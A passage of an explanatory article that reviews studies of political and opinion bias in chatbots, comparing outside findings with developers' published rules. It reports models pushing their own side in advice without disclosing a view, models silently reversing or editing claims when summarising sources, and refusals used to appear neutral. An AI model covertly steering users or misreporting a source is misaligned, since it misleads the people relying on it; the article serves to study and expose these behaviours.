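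| Kimi K3 | 64.5% | 55.6% | +0.20 | +0.32 |
| GLM-5.2 | 65.5% | 58.9% | +0.24 | +0.27 |

The average economic tilt of +0.31 corresponds to roughly 65% of the space for left-wing arguments and 35% for right-wing ones. When models opened an answer with an authoritarian argument, they rejected that argument 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.0% when they opened with a libertarian one.

A count of answers that mention both sides would miss all of this. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best in the Post's test, but Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older relative, had the second-largest economic tilt here. Gemini 3.1 Pro may also be more balanced in its emphasis, but the Post's test did not measure that.

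Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan don't treat the tilt as proof of unfair bias, since they did not judge whether the emphasised arguments were better. Only nine of their topics touch on economics, and they tested no base models. Part of the tilt may come from pretraining, since the Olmo 3 base model already leaned the same way as its later versions.

### Advice that leans towards the model's side

Pradhan and colleagues tested how models respond when a user already leans one way. They used 220 questions without a correct answer, covering public policy, moral dilemmas, etiquette, software choices and how far to trust AI. They made each of six models choose a side six times per question and treated its usual choice as the model's own position. Then, in new conversations, they asked for the best argument for a given side, for help with a hypothetical case, or for advice on a decision the user was facing.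 In the requests for help or advice, the user mentioned leaning towards one option.

Two judge models scored each reply from −4 to +4, with positive scores favouring the model's own side. If s₁ is the score when the user leans towards that side and s₂ the score when the user leans against it, then

influence of the model's position = (s₁ + s₂)/2,

influence of the user's position = (s₁ − s₂)/2.

If replies always support the user, they score +4 and −4, which gives 0 for the model's influence and 4 for the user's. If they support the model's side whatever the user thinks, the model's influence is 4 and the user's is 0.

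When asked for an argument, all six models argued either side almost equally well. The influence of the request averaged 3.87 out of 4, and the model's own position had almost none. When asked for advice or for help with a hypothetical case, every model relied more on its own position, but the size of the increase varied widely. On public policy, GPT-5.6 Terra, Ministral 14B and Qwen3.8-27B mostly went along with the user, and Grok 4.6 pushed its own side hardest. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B reached no verdict in about 88% of their replies.

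The last two models, Muse and Sonnet, seem equally reticent to a user, but they differ when they have to choose a position. Muse then took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions, while Sonnet did so on 4%. Muse never stated a view of its own in 282 policy replies, so those replies left out the strong preferences it showed when it had to choose.

The lean often showed up as criticism. In the hypothetical cases, replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly 46% of the time when the model's own choice was the opposite, and 16% when it was the same. Of the critical replies that opposed the user, 85% did not disclose that the model had a view. Claude Sonnet 5 criticised most often, and 42% of its critical replies disclosed a view, compared with 9% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 1% for Grok.

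Probes on the three open models could identify a model's side even when its replies didn't show it. Ministral followed the user's lean on policy almost perfectly, yet a probe identified its own side with 0.88 accuracy, against a baseline of 0.53. The researchers also pushed each model's activations against its side. Qwen's average score on hypothetical cases went from +1.29 to −1.76, and Ministral's advice also reversed, though about half of its replies were garbled at the full strength. Muse's answers barely changed. Random pushes of the same size did not cause the reversal, so the information the probe detects affects what at least two of the models write.

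A good adviser does some of this too. If a model chooses one software tool because it suits the job better, it should point out the drawbacks of the other, and a user may not care whether it calls this its opinion. The lack of disclosure matters more on moral questions, where the models pushed their own side more than four times as hard as on policy questions. The researchers attribute the differences between models to training, since all six can argue for either side on request. They didn't compare base models, so they can't say how much of each position came from pretraining.

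### Summaries that correct the source

A summary is a stricter test than advice because it is only meant to report what someone else wrote. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents that differed only in their central claim. One document in each pair made a claim that models agree with, and the other a conflicting claim. Each document presented its claim as the conclusion of a large study.

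A judge model classed a summary as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, with or without a clearly separate warning. It counted other changes as failures, including turning "confirmed" into "alleges", adding words such as "debunked" that the source doesn't contain, refusing to summarise, and silently reversing the claim. The measure is

gap = faithful share for claims the model agrees with − faithful share for claims it rejects.

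All 22 model versions had a positive gap, ranging from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points with a direct prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap and summarised only 66.7% of the conflicting documents faithfully.

For some open models, the researchers could measure the gap at different stages of post-training. It was small after training on example answers and much larger after training on preferences.

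| Model | Gap after example answers | Gap after preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 |

This is the clearest evidence here that a particular stage of later training makes a model override what it is given. The proposed reason is that preference data penalises a model heavily for repeating a harmful claim and only lightly for a poor summary, so it learns to avoid repeating such claims even when the task requires it. But safety examples can't be the whole cause, because in a controlled run without safety data, preference training still added 11.5 points to the gap, on top of 8.7 from training on example answers.

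Preference training also changed how Tulu 3 70B's summaries failed. On documents about sensitive topics such as health and social bias, the share that silently reversed the source's claim rose from 6.2% to 46.9%. Claude refused in 46.6% of cases on these topics and reversed the claim in only 1.3%. A refusal is less useful than a faithful summary, but readers can see it, while a reversed claim would leave them believing the source had found the opposite.

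The effect was much weaker on political and moral disputes. With a direct prompt, every model faithfully summarised at least 86.6% of documents on these subjects. Claude's rate fell to 30.7% when the researchers told it to reason first, because it often treated the source as satire or a thought experiment. Otherwise, models mostly altered claims that they had strong grounds to reject. In a political dispute, a summary is probably most likely to misreport one side's case when that case includes a factual claim that the model rejects.

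### When a firm answer is right

Some firmness after post-training may come from an effort to make models truthful. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues tested this possibility in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024). They trained reward models on true and false statements, then had them score pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same political topic. The reward models tended to score the left-leaning statement higher, although nobody had trained them to prefer a political side. Larger reward models leaned further left. Open reward models that other developers had trained on ordinary human preferences also leaned left.

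A sympathetic reading is that the left is correct more often on the facts in these datasets, so a model that learns to be truthful will agree with it more. That explanation works for settled questions such as human-caused climate change, and The Decoder points out that some right-leaning positions in the Post's test conflict with the scientific consensus.

That explanation doesn't account for everything Fulay and colleagues found. The reward models' political lean was strongest on climate, energy and labour unions, and weakest or reversed on taxes and the death penalty. Whether unions deserve more power is partly a question of values. The reward models may have learned to associate true statements with a style or a type of writer, much as models in the persona experiments linked unrelated facts. A developer who trains a model for truth could then also give it a political lean on questions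 that facts alone can't settle.

The reversal on the death penalty also means this kind of truthfulness training poorly explains the answers GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek gave on that subject in the Post's test.

### What developers promise, and what outsiders find

OpenAI publishes the rules for its models in the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the current version organises them around five values. One is honesty, which includes being truthful about a model's uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Objectivity remains a strong default. Users and developers may ask for a particular viewpoint, but a model should not guess which one they want, according to 林's (2026) report for a Taiwanese news site, *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*. OpenAI admits that its models do not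 yet fully meet the new rules, according to the same report.

The Post tested GPT-5.5 four months before this update, but the default was already in place by then. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* describes a section of an earlier version headed "Assume an objective point of view". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and judged them similar in substance. The difference between versions of the rules is therefore probably smaller than the difference between the rules and the models' behaviour.

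Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, has similar guidance. Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, avoid loaded terms and generally not volunteer opinions on divisive political issues. It should also avoid false balance and speak plainly where the evidence is clear. Both companies treat disputes about values differently from settled facts, at least in their written guidance.

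Anthropic and OpenAI report favourable results from their own tests. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) checked whether Claude helped equally well with paired requests from opposite political sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tested the company's models on differently slanted versions of the same questions, and separately estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies showed signs of political bias. That estimate covers all replies, most of which have nothing to do with politics, so it can't be compared with the Post's 80%.

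Much of the remaining gap comes from the tests using different tasks. Anthropic's test resembles arguing for a side on request, which all six models in the study by Pradhan and colleagues did almost perfectly. A model can pass it and still favor one side when someone requests advice or an open-ended answer. Claude Sonnet 5 rarely took a strong position on policy even when forced to choose, in line with Anthropic's rules, but 43% of Claude Opus 4.8's answers to the Post gave only one side's arguments.

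Refusing to answer is another way for a chatbot to look neutral. In a test of seven chatbots on two political quizzes, Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* found that Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly declined to answer, while the others' guardrails were easy to get around. A chatbot that refuses avoids taking a side, but the user learns nothing about the rival positions.

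Developers also concentrate on politics, where the press and governments watch them. Pradhan and colleagues found no comparable public evaluation of advice on contested moral questions, such as whether to report a colleague's wrongdoing despite a promise of confidentiality. All six models argued most strongly for their own side on these moral questions.
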